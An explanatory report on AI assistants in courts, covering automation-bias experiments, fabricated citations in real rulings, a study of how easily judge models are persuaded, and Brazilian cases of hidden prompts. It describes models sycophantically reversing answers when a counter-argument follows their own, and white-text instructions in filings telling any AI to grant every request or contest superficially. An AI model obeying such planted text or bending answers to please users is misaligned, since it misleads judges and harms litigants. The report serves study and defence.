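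Knowing that an assistant is wrong in one case out of ten helps a judge only up to a point, because the judge still has to work out which case it got wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress this difference between trusting a system to the right overall degree and telling its good advice from its bad.

Published error rates can also mislead. Of the inmates whom RisCanvi classifies as high-risk, 18% reoffend. Officials almost always agree with RisCanvi, but they do not see that figure when they use it. Agudo and colleagues present the 18% as a sign of poor prediction. It does show that most inmates labelled high-risk do not reoffend, but the label would still be informative if only 5% of the other inmates reoffended (an invented figure). An official would need both rates to know how much weight to give the label.

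People also seem more likely to follow a recommendation that fits their prior beliefs, including their prejudices. Green and Chen varied the defendant's race in another of their 2019 experiments. According to Agudo and colleagues, participants followed the algorithm more when it predicted high risk for a Black defendant or low risk for a white one. The Virginia judges who rejected recommended alternatives to prison more often for Black offenders may have been influenced in a similar way, although the researchers in that study could not observe the judges' reasons.

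There is less evidence on time pressure, and little of it comes from legal tasks. Shaw and Nave's puzzle solvers were not noticeably more likely to follow wrong advice when they had only 30 seconds. But a small observation in *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people may rely less on AI when they have plenty of time. While preparing a fact-checking experiment, the researchers watched a few people try it with no time limit. Many read the evidence and ignored the AI system. To get people to pay attention to it, the researchers set a limit of five minutes per claim and changed the question from whether the claim was true to whether to use the system's prediction. Judges with plenty of time might also ignore an assistant, but few judges have that much time.

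Studies disagree on how far expertise protects people from accepting a wrong recommendation. Agudo and colleagues justify using lay participants by citing a 2021 paper in which Green and Chen found that laypeople and professionals behaved alike, but the two studies that Nielsen and colleagues cite found differences between them. Experts can spot errors that a layperson would miss, such as a doctrine that no court has adopted. But they may also be more willing to sign a conclusion without reading the sources if it looks right, because their first impressions are usually good.

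### Explanations in place of evidence

Written reasons can make checking seem unnecessary, even though they give a judge something to check. Warren and colleagues studied this with 208 online workers, who judged an AI system's verdicts on factual claims of the kind news fact-checkers investigate. Some verdicts were wrong, and none of the material was about law. Participants could click to open two evidence documents behind each verdict. Some also saw a written explanation of the verdict, others saw an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and a control group saw only the system's certainty as a percentage.

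Participants in every group said the evidence was their most useful information. But those given a written explanation used the evidence less, and went back to it when the explanation seemed flawed or insufficient. People who said they trusted the system more relied more on its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied on the documents.

A false explanation may look good, so a judge who sensibly goes back to the evidence when an explanation looks weak can still miss errors. In the builder's case, the assistant's reason was clear and accurate but incomplete, and nothing in it would have prompted the judge to check page 410. Shaw and Nave did not test their chatbot's wrong answers without the confident explanations, so their experiment cannot show how much the explanations contributed to people accepting those answers.

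Links to sources may reassure people even if they don't open them. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier question-answering experiment in which people over-relied less on answers that listed sources, yet opened a source only 22–28% of the time. The experimenters had chosen reliable sources, and Warren and colleagues suggest that the benefit may have come more from the sources' reputation than from anything people read in them. An invented court case with a proper-looking citation would be about as reassuring.

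Vernier (2026), in *L'IA et les tribunaux*, reports a similar worry from Marie-Anne Paquette, chief justice of the Quebec Superior Court. She considers a fabricated citation more insidious than a weak argument because it looks legitimate. Once judges and their researchers can no longer trust citations, they may have to check every one. Paquette was talking about the parties' filings, but judges' own AI assistants can mislead them in the same way.

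### Two American orders

Judges have issued rulings containing errors of this kind. In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, issued a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that lasts until the court can hear the case properly. According to the news site MeriTalk, the order named plaintiffs and defendants who were not parties to the case, misquoted a statute and referred to sworn declarations by four people who had nothing to do with the case. In a letter to the head of the federal courts' administrative office, Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used the AI search tool Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant" to pull together public information from the case record.

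The other order came from Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, in a suit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. Grassley (2025), a letter to the judge from the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, lists the errors the company's lawyers had found. The opinion attributed to the defendants two statements that they were not alleged to have made. It quoted passages that did not appear in the decisions it cited. It also reported that courts had refused to dismiss earlier cases that they had dismissed.

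Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. Neals's policy already prohibited this, but staff had only heard it by word of mouth. The policy is now in writing. In Mississippi, Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently and staff to attach printed copies of all cited cases.

Both judges say their staff put an early draft on the public record before it had gone through the usual rounds of review. On this account, the errors got through because no careful reader had seen the draft. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use* describes the orders as ones the judges had approved. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully because neither judge's letter explains how an unreviewed draft became an official order, or whether the judge had read it.

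We therefore learn more from these cases about how courts check drafts than about how AI advice changes a judge's mind. But the New Jersey errors are relevant to the second question because they supported Neals's decision not to dismiss the investors' suit. The false case outcomes made it look as if other courts had done the same, and the invented statements made the company look more misleading. A reader who already expected to refuse dismissal would have had little reason to doubt any of this. Neals again refused to dismiss the case in his corrected opinion in August, so the errors may not have changed the outcome.

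In both cases, the losing side's lawyers pointed out the errors. Wingate's order stood for three days before the court replaced it. In New Jersey, the company's lawyers wrote to the court about three weeks after the opinion appeared. They had the money and good reason to look up each citation, which an unrepresented tenant or debtor may not have.

### Two Quebec decisions

In a larger case, a Quebec Superior Court judgment ordered payment of more than $120 million for commercial fraud. The defendants allege in their appeal that the judgment relies on Supreme Court of Canada decisions that do not exist, *La Presse* reported in March 2026. Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, according to *Where's the source for this?*, an article in the Canadian Bar Association's magazine, *National*.

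The defendants also allege that the judge quoted testimony no witness gave. Robert Diab, a law professor quoted by Charbonneau (2026) in *AI can't be trusted for decision-making in the courtroom*, thinks the judgment would be hard to defend if both allegations are true. The allegation about testimony may be more serious, because an appeal court can look up a case in minutes and decide the point of law afresh, but it usually relies on the trial judge for the facts.

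The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) notes that by 2024 several of the court's judges were already using AI tools personally, without institutional oversight. That is not evidence about this particular judgment. However, the controversy added to the urgency behind guidelines that Quebec's courts issued in September, according to The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026).

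The facts are clearer in a separate Quebec case, which involved an arbitrator (a private adjudicator chosen by the parties) rather than a judge. In August 2025 the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed a claim for about $1.2 million by an association of residential care providers. According to Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration*, his award cited five sources that did not exist (three court cases, an academic article and an arbitral award) and a real decision that did not support the point it was cited for.

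Justice Martin Sheehan annulled the award in April 2026, in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec*. He found that the arbitrator had delegated authority and failed to review the result, as Mondaq's *Delegating To AI* recounts. Quebec courts cannot annul an award for a legal error alone. The false authorities were the only legal support for the arbitrator's own reasoning, and neither party had raised them. The parties now have to agree on a new arbitrator and argue the matter again.

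A reader comment posted in the arbitrator's name under Droit-inc's *Hallucinations juridiques* (2026) gives a different account. The commenter claims to have written the whole award alone and to have completed the reasoning before the references were added. If so, the arbitrator decided first and used the tool only to support the decision. Agudo and colleagues recommend this order, and it would have kept the tool from determining the outcome. But it would not have protected the award, because the parties still received reasons that had no real support.

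### Why the laboratory looks worse than the courtroom

In Dane County, the printed bail recommendation changed about 5.6% of the judge's decisions and did not increase errors overall. In the laboratory, one wrong rating cut accuracy from 66% to 37%. Much of the difference between these results comes from what the researchers measured.

Experimenters plant errors and report what happens in those cases, whereas the Dane County researchers could measure only the balance of good and bad changes across all cases. The estimated 27 or so changes for the worse are less than 3% of the 948 hearings with a printout. If a quarter of the recommendations were wrong, for example, the same 27 would be about 11% of the wrong ones. That is still far below the laboratory figures, but the gap is smaller than the 3% figure suggests.

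The experimenters also planted many errors. A third of the ratings were wrong in both experiments by Agudo and colleagues, and about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. Frequent errors make a study efficient because each participant supplies several useful answers, but they also give participants more chances to notice that the adviser is unreliable. A judge using a court tool that went wrong once a month would have very few such chances, so in this respect the experiments may underestimate the danger of any single mistake.

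Participants were usually laypeople with little at stake. Only 12 of the 150 people in the first guilt experiment had worked or studied in the field of justice. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used novices and that seven simulated the AI system instead of running a real one. The Dane County judge, by contrast, had decided the same kind of question many hundreds of times. Most of the 22 experiments also had people decide in more than one step, typically once before the advice and once after. This lets researchers identify over-reliance in the strict sense, but courts seldom require people to decide before seeing the advice.

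The advice also differed. A judge can reject a bail recommendation solely because of local policy, whereas a rating of guilt addresses the same question the participant has to answer, using the same testimony. A participant who disagrees with the rating may well wonder what they have missed. A language-model assistant that recommends an outcome is closer to the rating of guilt in this respect, and it usually gives reasons too.

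The record of faulty rulings has the opposite weakness, because it includes only errors that somebody noticed. National's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026) counts 249 invented citations that Canadian courts and tribunals flagged between January 2024 and mid-April 2026, and notes that the total excludes any that went undetected. Nearly all of the 249 were in documents from the parties. Experimenters know which errors they planted, so they can also count the ones that participants miss.

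A court cannot directly apply an acceptance rate from an experiment, because the number of wrong decisions also depends on how often the recommendations are wrong. If people accept 40% of wrong recommendations when a third of all recommendations are wrong, they make about 13 wrong decisions in every 100 cases. If only two recommendations in 100 are wrong, they make at most two such decisions, even if they accept every recommendation. That risk might be tolerable for one judge with a few dozen motions, but a court with 30,000 default judgment requests a year could make up to 600 wrong decisions, mostly against people who never came to court.

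## Can a stronger advocate sway the AI system that advises the judge?

The wrong recommendations described so far were either accidental or planted by researchers. In a real dispute, the parties write much of what an AI assistant reads, and each wants it to recommend a ruling in their favour. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, start from a tension in the judge's role. Fairness requires a judge to hear both sides, which is pointless unless their arguments can change the judge's mind. But if the judge always agrees with the better advocate, the parties' choice of lawyer decides the case.

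The same tension applies to an assistant that advises the judge. It would be useless on any point the losing side was right to raise if no argument could change its recommendation. But if its recommendation follows the better-written brief, the judge in effect gets that brief's argument a second time, presented as neutral analysis. Suttle and Lillis measured persuadability, or how much a model's decision depends on who argued the case when the facts and the law stay the same.

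### Fifteen hard cases

On an easy question, a good argument merely helps a model find the right answer. Suttle and Lillis therefore wanted questions on which competent lawyers disagree. They used 15 appeals in which at least one judge had dissented, five each from the US federal courts of appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court.

GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as advocates. Each wrote ten arguments of up to 300 words for each side of each case, or 1,200 in total. The advocate always saw the facts and the legal question, and for half of the arguments it also saw a summary of what the real lawyers had argued. The instructions required every argument to be honest and faithful to the facts.

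Twenty judge models then ruled on the cases. Some were the same model allowed different amounts of reasoning before answering. In each trial, the judge model read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so no advocate systematically got the better case.

If two advocates win m₁ and m₂ of their n trials against each other, the judge model's pairwise persuadability is:

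p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, the score is 50/200, or 0.25. The score is how far the stronger advocate's win rate is above 50%, so it runs from 0 to 0.5. Suttle and Lillis also averaged the score over all six pairings of the four advocates.

If the judge always gives the same answer to the same papers, a score of 0.25 means that swapping the advocates changes which party wins in at least half of the disputes. Suppose the two advocates argue each of 100 disputes twice, swapping sides in between. A score of 0.25 is a 75% win rate, so the stronger advocate wins 150 of the 200 hearings and the weaker one wins 50, a lead of 100. When the same party wins both hearings, each advocate gets one win and the lead doesn't change. When the stronger advocate wins from both sides, the lead grows by two, so this must happen in at least 50 disputes. In general,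 the share of disputes in which the swap changes the winner is at least twice the score.

The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of trials on average, depending on the judge model. In the most unequal pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, it won between 63% and over 90%. Learned Hand's court assistant runs on models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. When the larger models from these companies judged, the stronger advocate won 60% to 63% of trials on average. By the reasoning above, swapping the advocates would change these models' answers in roughly a fifth or more of these hard cases.

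Chance accounts for part of the lowest scores, because the formula counts any departure from an even split and 100 coin tosses seldom land exactly 50–50. A judge model that decided by coin toss would score about 0.04 on average, while the lowest average in the study was 0.08. All the results were statistically significant, but the smallest probably overstate the advocates' influence.

Three hundred words is also short for a brief, and neither advocate could answer the other. In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated whole Chinese civil trials, with separate models as judge, plaintiff and defendant. In 30 cases, they rated how closely the simulated judgment matched the real one. The average rating was 5.47 in the ordinary version, 5.82 with the plaintiff's role strengthened, and 4.91 with the defendant's role strengthened. The ratings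 do not show who won, and they came from the same model that played the judge. But they suggest that a stronger party can still change the result when the other side can reply.

### Two ways to score zero

Suppose one judge model works out that the landlord should win and rules that way whichever advocate represents the landlord. Another model cannot follow either argument and picks a winner at random. The stronger advocate wins half the time with either model, so both models score zero, but only the first would be useful to a court.

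Suttle and Lillis ran two more tests to tell these apart. In the first, they repeated the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. In the second, each judge model decided a case without any arguments and then read a single argument, written by GPT-5.1, for the opposite result. The argument came either in a fresh question or in a reply below the model's own answer in the same conversation. The table shows five of the 20 judge models.

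| Judge model | Stronger advocate's average win rate | Win rate in the most unequal pairing | Winner changed when order reversed | Answer changed by one-sided argument, asked afresh | The same, below its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (3.1 in the last three columns) | 61% | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
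| DeepSeek 3.1, no reasoning | 69% | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

GPT-5 nano had the lowest average score in the study, evidently because it couldn't tell the arguments apart rather than because it was independent. Reversing their order changed its answer more than half the time, and a one-sided argument changed it about four times in five. The low scores of the three large commercial models are better explained by their own analysis of the case, because they rarely changed their answers when they read the opposing argument afresh.

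Claude Sonnet 4.5 was five times as likely to change its answer when the opposing argument appeared below its own earlier conclusion. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user that comes from training models to be helpful. This could easily mislead a conscientious judge who tests a recommendation by pasting in the losing side's best argument. If the assistant changes its answer, the judge may mistake this for careful reconsideration.

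Courts also hear only one side's arguments when a party stays away, as most defendants in Los Angeles debt cases do. Most of the smaller or openly available models changed their answer in 70% to 93% of cases when they started fresh and read only one side. Courts may prefer openly available models for security, because they can run them on their own computers without sending case files to a company.

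The results on order are harder to interpret. Suttle and Lillis argue that ordinary inconsistency doesn't fully explain why decisions changed when the arguments were reversed, because the models were fairly consistent when they decided without any arguments. This is convincing for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave its usual answer 97% of the time. Two runs at that rate would disagree at most 6% of the time (2 × 0.97 × 0.03), well below the 18% in the table. But Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 92% of the time, so two runs could disagree up to 15% of the time even with the order unchanged. Its 11% may therefore be ordinary inconsistency. The losing party would still have reason to object, because the facts, law and arguments were the same both times.

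### Better law or better prose?

An advocate can win by raising a point that the judge would have missed, which should improve the ruling, or by putting a familiar point more fluently without adding substance. If the stronger models won mainly by finding better points, showing every advocate the real lawyers' arguments should have narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker advocates. The gap narrowed for 14 of the 20 judge models, but never by a statistically significant amount.

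Suttle and Lillis then had two versions of the same advocate argue against each other, one given the real lawyers' arguments and one without them. They tested two advocates with four judge models. The version with the lawyers' arguments won more often in all eight comparisons, with win rates from 51% to 68%. However, the four judge models appear to have ruled on the same pairs of arguments, so these are not eight independent results. The extra material helped GPT-4o more than GPT-5.1, as one would expect if it supplied points that a weak advocate had missed. Legal content therefore makes some difference, but the study doesn't show how much of the stronger advocates' advantage comes from style.

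The judge models were generally easier to persuade on American cases than on Irish ones. Suttle and Lillis take this as another sign that the content of an argument matters, since models contain more information about American law and should be better at recognising a good argument about it. With only five cases from each country, though, the difference could easily come from the particular disputes.

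Two law graduates also compared 180 pairs of arguments for the same side and chose the one they thought more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 pairs, which is little better than chance. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the judge models did. But neither rated GPT-4o lowest, although it was consistently the least persuasive to the judge models. The models may be responding to something that lawyers don't value, but two graduates with such low agreement are weak evidence of what lawyers value.

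The judge models also differed. The advocate who made more separate arguments won 55% to 59% of the time with the four Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba as judges, but only 43% to 45% with Gemini 3 Pro. Opening with a precedent was associated with winning before the Claude models and with losing before Gemini 3 Pro. These are only correlations, and an advocate who can open with a strong precedent probably has a strong case anyway. Still, the differences give a litigant a reason to find out which model the court uses.

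### Are human judges any steadier?

None of this shows that models are easier to sway than judges. Clients pay for good lawyers because they expect judges to respond to good advocacy, and Suttle and Lillis did not test any judges. They acknowledge this and say that models should be compared with senior lawyers and judges, not with the paid survey respondents that most persuasion studies use.

A matched test could be modest in size. Seven judges ruling on all 15 cases would produce 105 rulings, enough to estimate the stronger advocate's win rate in one pairing to within about ten percentage points. With 31 judges, the margin would be under five points.

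Some studies of other influences do include people. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) reused an experiment in which 120 people in Poland read simplified versions of real criminal cases. The participants included judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people without legal training. Each case had one block of incriminating evidence and one of exonerating evidence, in either order. Participants rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10, some only at the end and others also after the first block. Bessis and colleagues put the same cases to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, 720 times each.

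The table shows how much higher the average final rating was when the incriminating evidence came last.

| | Rated only at the end | Also rated midway |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

Both people and models gave more weight to whatever came last, but this effect was much weaker in GPT-5.2 than in people, which is an argument in its favour. Telling GPT-4o to take its time reduced the effect by about 0.3 points, while telling it to act as a legal expert made no reliable difference. The midway ratings suggest that an assistant that gives a provisional view before reading the whole file may become more sensitive to order.

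*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) compared GPT-4o with 31 American federal judges from an earlier experiment. In that experiment, the judges decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, and the researchers varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. The judges responded to sympathy and not to precedent, while GPT-4o did the opposite. Law students given the same case had behaved like GPT-4o. Posner and Saran tried and failed to prompt the model into deciding more like the judges.

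In a later experiment, human judges had to decide which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute. Their answers were inconsistent and sometimes wrong, while AI models made no mistakes, according to *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's report of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. Posner still thinks strict rule-following may be a weakness.

Whether GPT-4o or the judges did better depends on whether sympathy should have counted. A defendant's character is often relevant to sentencing, but it is harder to see why it should affect whether a precedent applies. A lawyer trying to influence GPT-4o would gain less from a moving story, and more from a well-chosen precedent, than one trying to influence a judge.

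Models still respond to some things outside the law. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models from 2025 on short invented stories. All of them rated a student as more moral if a classmate had broken her iPad, by 0.5 to 1.9 points on a nine-point scale, compared with 0.5 for people in earlier research. They also awarded employees 1.6 to 3.1 times as much compensation for the same discrimination if the employer was a prestigious company, compared with about three times for people. An expert witness's elite university influenced the models less than it had influenced people. Liu ran each prompt only ten times and used one story for most effects, so the comparisons with people are rough.

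*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, September 2026) tested 20 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 500 invented criminal cases. Each model played jurors with different political views and gave verdicts with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. Depending on the model, the statement left 68% to 86% of verdicts unchanged. For 15 of the 20 models, it made the average verdict harsher, sometimes because a simulated juror treated remorse as an admission of guilt.

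With GPT-5.5, 8.8% of verdicts were milder when the statement was included and 9.0% were harsher. Random variation between runs would produce a similar balance, so the statements may have had almost no effect on that model. Claude Opus 4.6's verdicts shifted more often toward harshness, with 7.9% milder and 13.7% harsher. These results suggest that emotional appeals are a poor way to sway recent models. They are weaker evidence about legal argument, which moved the judge models in Suttle and Lillis's study. No published study appears to have repeated that two-sided test with the newest models.

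### Where advocacy becomes manipulation

The advocates in that study had to be honest. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond when the legal material is false. They wrote 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how European Union laws repeal, extend or correct one another, and gave models the relevant legal texts. Then they altered these, for example by changing the date on which a law took effect or the places where it applied. The models had permission to disregard anything that looked misleading, but they still trusted the altered texts too much. Larger models were more prone to this.

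This could be consistent with Suttle and Lillis's finding that larger models were harder to move with a one-sided argument, because a model may treat an advocate's argument as one side's opinion and a passage of legislation as the law. If so, a party who quotes a repealed regulation as though it were still in force could have more success with a large model than one who only argues well.

Misquoting the law to a court is plainly wrong, whether a person or an AI system reads it, and so is hiding instructions to the court's AI system in a filing. Lawyers have long put their best point first and tailored their arguments to the judge, and these practices are acceptable. The difficult cases are techniques that are truthful and visible but work only because of how the AI system responds.

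In the hypothetical dispute over the builder's extra work, suppose the builder's lawyer learns that the court's assistant tends to overlook emails deep in the file and favours whichever side makes more arguments. The lawyer moves the March 3 email from page 410 to the first paragraph of the brief and adds six weak arguments. Moving the email helps the assistant, and therefore the judge, get the case right. The six arguments are neither false nor hidden, but the lawyer added them to increase the number of arguments, not because they are good reasons for the builder to win.

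One way to distinguish manipulation from ordinary advocacy is to ask whether the technique would still work if the judge knew about it. A judge who learned why the email was in the first paragraph would still want to read it, but one who learned why the brief contained six weak arguments would discount them, along with any recommendation that depended on them. One objection is that much ordinary advocacy also loses some of its force once the listener notices the technique, and nobody calls that manipulation. But a judge listening to a lawyer at least has the chance to notice, whereas when the technique works on the assistant, the judge sees only the recommendation.

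The assistant's stated reasons may not reveal that the number of arguments influenced its recommendation. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) describes tests of models that assess non-legal writing. Labels giving the writer's age changed the models' verdicts, but their explanations almost never mentioned age. Labels giving the writer's education also changed verdicts, and most of the models did not acknowledge this. Labels giving the writer's gender had no consistent effect. If court assistants behave similarly, they would give plausible legal reasons for a recommendation without mentioning that the number of arguments had influenced it.

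A rule against such techniques would be hard to enforce, because many lawyers include weak arguments out of habit or caution. Courts might do better to make the assistant less sensitive to them, for instance by having it follow legal doctrine more closely.

### Who gets to rehearse

A lawyer can learn what persuades an AI assistant only by testing arguments on it, which is already possible in one kind of arbitration. In autumn 2025 the American Arbitration Association launched an AI Arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely on paper. It assesses the case and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews, according to LawNext's *American Arbitration Association Launches Resolution Simulator Expanding Its AI Arbitrator Tool* (2026). In March 2026 the association added a Resolution Simulator, which applies the same reasoning and gives one party a simulated decision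 (American Arbitration Association, 2026). That party enters the arguments for both sides and can see the result before filing a claim, according to the association's *Resolution Simulator* page.

The association presents the simulator as a way to understand a dispute, plan a strategy and perhaps settle. These benefits are real, since a contractor who learns early that a claim is weak may save both sides the cost of pursuing it. But the user has to guess what the other side will argue, which is an important limitation in a rehearsal.

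The risk comes from using the simulator repeatedly. Suppose a weak claim has a one in ten chance of winning each time a party tries a new draft. After 20 drafts, the chance that at least one has won is 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰). If the simulator's answers vary at random, a winning draft may be no better than the others and could well lose in the real case. A careful party would therefore run the winning draft several more times. If it keeps winning, the party has found wording that improves its chances with the system, though the facts and the law haven't changed since the first draft.

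Parties may not need an official simulator, because court assistants often run on commercial models that anyone can use. A lawyer could build a rough copy, although it would lack the court's own instructions and document search. Companies that file many lawsuits can also test different wording in real cases. A debt buyer with 1,000 similar claims can file half with one version of its complaint and half with another, then see which does better. A tenant facing eviction usually has only one case and so can't make this comparison.

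In Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"*, Suttle said that the more persuadable a decision-maker is, "the greater the advantage to those with the resources to engage the best advocates". This applies to human judges too. Suttle and Lillis want anyone who evaluates a legal decision tool to measure how persuadable it is and disclose the result, but they do not call for courts to stop using AI.

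AI could also reduce the inequality. The strongest advocate in the study was GPT-5.1, a model available to the general public. A tenant who uses a good model to write a response may come much closer to matching the landlord's lawyer than one who writes it alone, at least if the judge's AI assistant responds to the qualities that made GPT-5.1 persuasive in the study. The advantage might then go to whoever has the newer model. But a model cannot supply a missing receipt, pay for an expert's report or help a defendant who never responds.

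How much an advocate's influence on the assistant affects the ruling depends on the judge. Suttle warned that even a tool used only for research and case analysis shapes people's decisions, especially when they are short of time. In the Dane County bail trial, seeing the printed recommendation removed about a fifth of the disagreements between the judge and the formula. That result allows a very rough estimate of the effect. If swapping the advocates changes an assistant's recommendation in a fifth of hard cases, and the judge's ruling follows in a fifth of those, the swap would change about four rulings in every 100 hard cases. Judges might follow a reasoned legal recommendation more or less often than a bail score.

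The estimate covers only the influence an advocate has on the judge through the assistant. The judge normally reads the same briefs and may already be leaning towards the stronger advocate. If that advocate has also swayed the assistant, its recommendation would then look like independent confirmation.

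## Can a party hide instructions to the court's AI system in a filing?

Parties have already tried to hide instructions to AI systems in filings. In 2026, courts in Brazil and one court in Connecticut sanctioned people for filings that contained text meant for an AI system and invisible to human readers. Even a very polished brief gives an assistant reasons that the judge and the other side can also read, but a party who hides an instruction tells the assistant what to write without giving reasons.

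### Why it is possible

Prompt injection can work because a language model receives the judge's request and the party's filing as a single stream of text. Engineers can mark where the filing begins and train the model to treat it as material to analyse, but this doesn't always work. Bush and Gray (2026) explain in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* that models have no reliable mechanism for treating outside text only as data.

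Court filings make the distinction harder to draw because they are full of requests. A Brazilian appeal normally ends by asking the court to grant it. A sentence ordering the reader to grant everything differs from that request mainly in its tone and intended reader.

The text can be invisible to people because they can't see letters that match the colour of the page, but software that extracts the text usually keeps the letters and ignores their colour.

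Hidden text can change a ruling only if the court puts the filing through an AI tool, the tool passes the text to the model, the model follows it, and the judge relies on the result without noticing the manipulation. A judge may well question a draft that grants a weak appeal, but a slanted summary is harder to spot. CIJMG's *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), a technical note from the intelligence centre of the Minas Gerais state courts in Brazil, gives the example of a hidden instruction to leave out the other side's arguments.

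### Two lawyers in Parauapebas

The first known sanction for hiding such instructions came on 12 May 2026 from a labour court in Parauapebas, in northern Brazil. A worker had sued an employer for R$842,500 over three years of unregistered employment. The petition contained an instruction in white text for any AI system to contest the petition superficially and not to challenge the documents, whatever other command it received.

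Defendants, not judges, contest petitions, so the instruction would have been most useful against a defence lawyer who drafted a reply with a chatbot. According to the translation quoted by Zeller in *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing*, the judge, Luiz Carlos de Araújo Santos Junior, found that the lawyers were targeting any AI system used by the opposing party or the court.

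Santos Junior relied on the general duties of good faith in Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure. He treated the hidden text as an act against the dignity of justice, a category similar to contempt of court, and fined the two lawyers 10% of the value of the claim, about R$84,250 or $16,000. He also reported them to the bar and to the labour court's internal affairs office. According to Lerer's *When Text Became a Weapon*, he did not fine the worker because he reasoned that a client lacks the technical knowledge and has no access to the drafting. The state bar then suspended both lawyers for 30 days, according to *Prompt injection em petições deflagra multas a advogados* (2026), an Estado de Minas article that also promotes a company's detection tool.

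Accounts differ on who found the text. The court used Galileu, an AI assistant that another Brazilian labour court had developed. The developers say Galileu detected the passage, alerted the user and blocked the text, and that the judge then examined it, according to a statement reproduced in AI Incident Database's *Hidden Prompt Injection in Brazilian Labor-Court Petition Reportedly Tried to Manipulate Galileu* (2026). Lerer credits a clerk who changed the font colour. The judgment, in the translation quoted by Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection*, states that the court identified the text while processing the petition through the system, and that changing the font colour revealed the words.

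The accounts are compatible if Galileu issued an alert and a person then found the hidden text. But the quoted passage does not mention an alert, and the fullest description of Galileu's role comes from the institution that built the system.

Nobody has reported that the instruction changed any output. The employer never answered the suit, so there was no defence for the instruction to weaken. The judge upheld the worker's claim in part.

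### The reports from Minas Gerais

There is less evidence from Minas Gerais. The OECD's *Lawyers Use Prompt Injection to Manipulate Judicial AI Systems in Brazil*, an incident report with an AI-generated summary, names the state's Court of Justice as a target and mentions sanctions and investigations, but doesn't identify a case. The technical note from the state's courts, dated a week before the Parauapebas ruling, doesn't identify a local case either.

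In May, a group of lawyers told Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (STJ), which hears appeals on federal law from all over the country, that filings in 11 criminal cases it had already decided showed signs of hidden commands. The cases came from Minas Gerais, two other states and the Federal District, according to GZH's *STJ abre investigação sobre manipulação de inteligência artificial em processos* (2026).

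On 20 May the STJ ordered a police inquiry. Correio Braziliense's *STJ abre investigação sobre fraude para manipular IA da corte* (2026) reported that the court's president, Herman Benjamin, said its AI system, STJ Logos, already contained specific commands to stop such tricks, and that the court said its security layers had neutralised the attempts. That may be right, but defensive commands are also text, which the model has to weigh against the text in the filing. Bush and Gray warn that no model-level technique reliably stops every injection.

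The Minas Gerais note classifies hidden instructions, in order of gravity, as bad-faith litigation, an act against the dignity of justice, and potentially the crime of procedural fraud, which covers tampering with evidence to mislead a judge. The note says a judge must warn a person before imposing a fine for an act against the dignity of justice, so it suggests first asking the party whether the filing contains a hidden prompt. If the party falsely answers no, it has also lied to the court.

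According to the note, judges must never let an AI system decide the merits of a case. But its sample defensive prompt instructs the system to draft the section that condemns the party and sets the fine at the maximum.

### An appeal in Bahia

In June the bar in the Brazilian state of Rondônia provisionally suspended a lawyer after a judge there found hidden commands in a filing, according to Rondônia Dinâmica's *OAB RO afasta cautelamente advogado investigado por uso de prompt injection* (2026). In a note, the National Council of Justice (CNJ, 2026), which oversees Brazil's courts, described the risk as inherent in models that process parties' documents and no longer hypothetical.

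On 1 July the regional labour court for Bahia, the Tribunal Regional do Trabalho da 5ª Região, ruled on a motorcycle courier's appeal. Its ruling explains much more clearly how the hidden text was detected. While the judge's staff were preparing a draft, Galileu issued an alert for "anomalous imperative behaviour". The staff pasted the appeal into a word processor and found a sentence in white text below the lawyer's name, ordering the reader to grant every request in the appeal. The court's technology department confirmed the finding.

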